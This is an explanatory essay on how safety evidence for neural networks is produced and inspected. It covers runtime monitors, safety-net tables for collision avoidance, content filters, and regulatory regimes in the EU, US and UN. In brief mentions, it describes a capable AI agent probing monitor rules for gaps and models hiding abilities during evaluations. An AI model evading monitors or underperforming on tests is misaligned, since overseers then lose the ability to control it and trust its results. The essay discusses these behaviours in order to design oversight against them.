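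The monitor must also have a safe action available. An aircraft can often ignore a faulty system and use another, but a car that brakes hard on a fast road may cause a crash. If the monitor checked for obstacles ten times a second and gave a false alarm in one check in a million, the car would brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. A wider safety margin would cause more false alarms.

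SMIRK's cage lacks the features that Rushby's calculation depends on. Its main part is another trained network that nobody could plausibly call perfect. The cage can also only prevent braking, which means fewer false alarms but more missed pedestrians. A monitor that can only add braking has the opposite effect.

### A network with a list of its mistakes

Engineers can do better than a monitor when they have a complete specification. Christensen and colleagues studied "safety nets" for simplified versions of two aircraft collision avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbing or descending. In both, a large table lists the right advice for every point on a grid of distances, speeds and the other inputs. The real systems' tables are too large for current aircraft computers, so researchers train networks to reproduce them in less space.

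To build a safety net, the engineers run the network on every entry in the table and store the entries it gets wrong in a second, smaller table. In use, the system checks the smaller table first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there. The system's output matches the original table at every grid point even if the network is poor, though a worse network makes the smaller table longer.

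| System | Grid points | Network alone correct | Network and small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The network trains on every entry in the table and then has to pass a test on the same entries. This is acceptable because the table contains every case that matters, so the network doesn't have to handle unseen ones. It would be a serious error for a pedestrian detector, whose test pictures represent scenes it has never encountered.

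Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that a conventional table for the real system would need, but their versions of the system are much simpler. A plain list with one byte for the best advice at each grid point would take only about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the safety nets take. The study therefore shows how to guarantee the outputs, but does not yet show a saving in memory. The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Between them, the system uses the advice for the nearest point, which might be wrong for the actual situation.

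A pedestrian detector can't have a safety net of this kind, because nobody has a table with the right answer for every possible image.

### Cheaper proofs and rules that nobody can write

Monitors become more attractive as it gets easier to prove that conventional software works. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now do much of this work, and a separate program checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. A proof can show, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

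A carmaker could use such tools to prove that its monitor sends the brake command whenever the measured gap is too short. The proof would make it easier to defend the claim that programming errors are unlikely, and more of the remaining doubt would then be about the requirements and the sensors. A proof would not have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because MCAS did what its requirements specified.

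For a general-purpose language model, the main obstacle is writing a rule that a monitor can check. Some rules about an AI agent's actions are easy to check, such as bans on opening a network connection, deleting a file outside its folder or spending more than $100. Conventional software can enforce these without understanding the agent's reasons. However, a capable agent may search for gaps in the rules, so the monitor has to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them as well as accidental violations.

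No short program can check whether an answer about chest pain is dangerous or whether a chemistry lesson would help a poisoner. Developers use filters for this, but the filters are usually trained models that also make mistakes. In the earlier example, a service's model could give 10,000 dangerous answers a day. If its filter misses 1% of dangerous answers, and its failures are independent of the model's, about 100 would get through each day. If the filter fails on the same unusual wordings that mislead the model, the number could approach 10,000. Testers can find out which estimate is closer only by attacking the model and the filter together.

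## What regulators inspect: the developer, the system or both

The law that applies determines whether anyone outside the company sees the evidence for a network's safety. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, recognise faces or act as safety components in medical devices. Article 17 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to run a quality management system. Article 15 requires the system itself to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but gives no figure. The pedestrian detector is almost entirely exempt from these rules because the EU regulates cars through its vehicle legislation.

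### Providers that assess themselves

Most providers of high-risk systems check their own work. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas, and *Article 43* (European Commission text) prescribes self-assessment for seven of them, including hiring and education. Under *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system does too. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

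The documentation has to include test reports, so self-assessment involves artifact evidence, but the provider chooses the tests and judges the results. Software that ranks job applicants can therefore go on sale without an outside check.

National market surveillance authorities can investigate products already on sale. The European Commission's text of *Article 74* gives them full access to the documentation and to the training and test data, as far as their task requires. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after tests and audits based on the provider's material have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

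### Assessment by a notified body

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products, as TÜV Rheinland was for PIP's breast implants. The AI Act involves notified bodies in two situations. For biometrics, such as face recognition, a provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. For a product that already needs outside assessment under other EU law, as many medical devices do, the notified body adds the AI requirements to its usual review.

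The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* sets out the procedure for biometrics. The notified body first decides whether the provider's quality management system satisfies Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation of each AI system, with "full access to the training, validation, and testing data sets" where relevant and necessary. It can ask for more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself.

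The notified body can see the model's parameters, including its weights, only if it needs them to assess compliance and submits a reasoned request, and only "after all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted". Leaving the parameters until last suits a claim about how often a system misidentifies people, because testers can measure that from outside. It doesn't suit formal verification, which needs the weights.

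An application can fail because the development process was flawed, even if the system performs well. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The certificate must identify the system it covers, and the provider has to report any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it may run further tests.

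The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires more process evidence on the route for medical devices and similar products. Notified bodies on that route previously had to apply only Annex VII's rules on data, tests and parameters, but they must now also assess the quality management system.

The amendment also changed who picks the assessor in some cases. Under Annex VII, a provider can usually choose any notified body. But if a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or a system forms part of a very large online platform, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body, so the provider no longer chooses its assessor, as in the reform that worked in Gujarat. Unlike in Gujarat, the provider still pays the assessor directly.

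### What a harmonised standard changes

Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities.

EN 18286, the standard for quality management, has this status. Digital Policy Alert reports that Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited it, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act, with others to follow, so prEN 18229-2, the standard on accuracy and robustness, was still a draft when EN 18286 appeared.

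EN 18286 covers the requirements on the provider, but harmonised standards for the requirements on the system are still missing. A provider can therefore currently gain a presumption that its organisation complies, but not that its system is accurate. This matters most in biometrics, where providers need the system standards to assess themselves. Until those standards arrive, or the Commission issues its own specifications in their place, biometrics providers will need a notified body to carry out the assessment.

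Even a finished accuracy standard might not set a minimum score, for the reasons the JRC researchers gave. Another draft, prEN 18285, concerns the assessors. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it lists the types of evidence needed for each requirement of the Act, which should make decisions more consistent across notified bodies.

Because these standards have legal force, it also matters who writes them. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations that develop them (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

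The missing standards have also delayed the law. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a neural network counts as such a change, because it changes all the weights without necessarily changing anything an engineer would call the design.

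### General-purpose models

The EU's AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, without a certificate. But it requires developers of the most capable ones, which it calls models with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this.

Developers who sign the Code must examine four risks for every such model: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their tests must try to bring out everything the model can do, including abilities it might hide during an evaluation. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They send the results to the AI Office in a report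 on the model.

The Code also covers the developer's organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people assigned them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor could confirm all this without running the model. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives signatories no presumption that they comply with the law.

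The European Commission can also examine the model itself. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets its AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer has not provided enough of the information requested, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, and companies that refuse access can be fined.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask a company for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's internal state during a conversation, and to have all the access that the company's own employees have. It can make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep test questions secret.

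The Commission can legally examine far more of a chatbot's model than a notified body can normally examine of a face recognition system. But a notified body must finish its assessment before the system goes on sale, while the AI Office does not have to evaluate any particular model, before or after release. The Commission's power will have little effect unless the office has staff who can analyze model weights.

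### The FDA's attempt to approve developers

The FDA made the clearest attempt to approve the developer instead of each product. In 2017 it launched Pre-Cert, a pilot for software that is a medical device in its own right, such as an app that checks for irregular heart rhythms. Developers can update such software every few weeks, and the agency worried that its usual product reviews were too slow. It chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

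The FDA planned to appraise each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A company that passed could sell its low-risk software without a review and would get a shorter review for riskier products. In return, it would share data on how its products performed in use, so even this scheme did not rely on process evidence alone. To test the scheme, the FDA checked whether, for products it had already reviewed, a company appraisal plus a shorter review would have supplied the same information as the original review.

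In October 2018, three US senators questioned whether the FDA had the legal authority for such a scheme and how it would measure excellence. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, largely for legal reasons. Existing law still required it to judge each device, so it could try the new approach only on a narrow range of products, and the nine companies provided few suitable ones. The agency concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation.

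The pilot didn't show whether approving developers leads to good or bad software, because nobody compared the safety of products approved in the two ways. One weakness of approving developers is that an appraisal can go out of date even if the software hasn't changed. Google bought one participant, Fitbit, in 2021, and another, Pear Therapeutics, went bankrupt in 2023, so a 2017 appraisal of either company's culture would have needed redoing within a few years.

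### Approving an update before it exists

Since December 2022, Congress has also allowed the FDA to handle frequent updates by approving a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

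A manufacturer might have a network that detects eye disease in pictures from two types of camera and want to add a third type later. The plan could specify how many pictures the manufacturer will collect from the new camera, who will label them, and how it will retrain the network. It could also require the new version to find at least 87% of diseased eyes and clear at least 90% of healthy ones, with no loss of accuracy on the two older cameras. If the retrained network falls short, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Using the network to detect a different disease would need a new application.

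The FDA approves a process, but every new set of weights still has to pass a test, which is a sensible way to use both kinds of evidence. However, the agency gives up the chance to review the results before patients are exposed to the new version.

Repeated attempts could undermine the test. Suppose a version that is slightly too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries ten such versions, each on fresh pictures, the chance that at least one passes is

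1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

When a developer picks the best of many trained networks, a reviewer who wants to interpret its passing result needs a record of the failed attempts.

The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't trigger a new assessment.

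### Two ways to approve a car

American law regulates the finished car. Manufacturers certify that each model meets the federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the model before sale. NHTSA buys some cars, tests them, and can order a recall if they fail or have a dangerous defect.

One of these standards would apply directly to the pedestrian detector. In 2024 NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in most new cars, originally by September 2029. In one test, an adult-sized dummy crosses the road in front of a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, and the car must stop without touching it. Other tests use a child-sized dummy that runs out from behind parked cars, or take place in the dark. The car must also drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard.

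NHTSA's testers don't need to know whether the car contains a neural network, or how anyone trained it. The rule resembles the tipping test for baby walkers and shares its limits. The tests use dry roads, clear air and dummies whose appearance is known in advance. A detector that missed one pedestrian in 100 would have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of completing 20 runs without a miss. The rule will force the worst systems off the market, but it can't establish the miss rates required for the pedestrian detector's assurance case.

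There is no comparable federal test for self-driving cars. If a driverless car meets the ordinary standards, its maker needs no federal approval, although some states, including California, require a permit. Regulators therefore depend heavily on evidence from the road, which can be incomplete when companies report it themselves. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. NHTSA later fined Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its first crash reports.

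The United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have a safety management system that covers the car from development through use on the road, and UN News (2026) reports that auditors will check it. They must also write a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a database entry for the proposed global text, manufacturers must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, then monitor and report on it after sale. Simulators must also meet credibility criteria.

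Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, said they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the March session. In the version described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the car must meet a qualitative benchmark, driving at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Without crash figures for such drivers, two national authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions.

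The rules come in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries, including those of the EU, whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and generally accept one another's approvals. The other form, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that each country must still put the Global Technical Regulation into effect through its own rulemaking. That may be difficult in the United States, where the law requires vehicle standards to be "stated in objective terms". A fixed braking test easily meets this requirement, but it is much less clear that an auditor's opinion of a safety case would.

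### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mostly regulates the developer. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties for companies that have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, securing their models' weights and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. As under ISO/IEC 42001, a company mainly has to follow rules it wrote itself.

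Some duties do concern the model. Before releasing a new or substantially changed one, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. The law sets no test for models to pass and gives the state no right to examine them. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

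New York came closer to regulating the model itself. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

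The ban would have been hard to apply, since nobody had defined how much risk was unreasonable or how to measure it. But it would have let the state argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release, even if the developer had followed its own framework. Under the final text, the state would mostly have to show that the developer had broken its own rules, made false statements or failed to report something.

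### The regimes side by side

The table lists the evidence that people outside the company see, or can demand, under each regime.

| Regime | Process evidence | Artifact evidence | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU self-assessment | Documents and data, if an authority asks after release | Test reports, and source code as a last resort | Reports of serious incidents |
| EU notified body | Audit of the quality system; access to data | Test reports, the body's own tests if needed, and parameters as a last resort | Periodic audits; reports of serious incidents |
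| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Risk framework and responsibilities, for developers who sign the Code | Developer's evaluations; the Commission's own, with access to weights | Reports of serious incidents |
| FDA Pre-Cert (ended in 2022) | Appraisal of the company | Shorter review, or none for low-risk software | Performance data from the company |
| FDA planned updates | Protocol for data, retraining and tests | Full review of the first version; company's tests of later ones | Reports of injuries and malfunctions |
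| US vehicle standards | None required | Fixed tests of the finished car | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |
| UN rules on automated driving | Audit of the safety management system | Safety case; tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads | Monitoring and reporting after sale |
| California | Published safety framework | Developer's summary of its risk assessments | Incident reports, normally within 15 days |
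| New York, from 2027 | Published safety framework | Developer's summary of its risk assessments | Incident reports within 72 hours |
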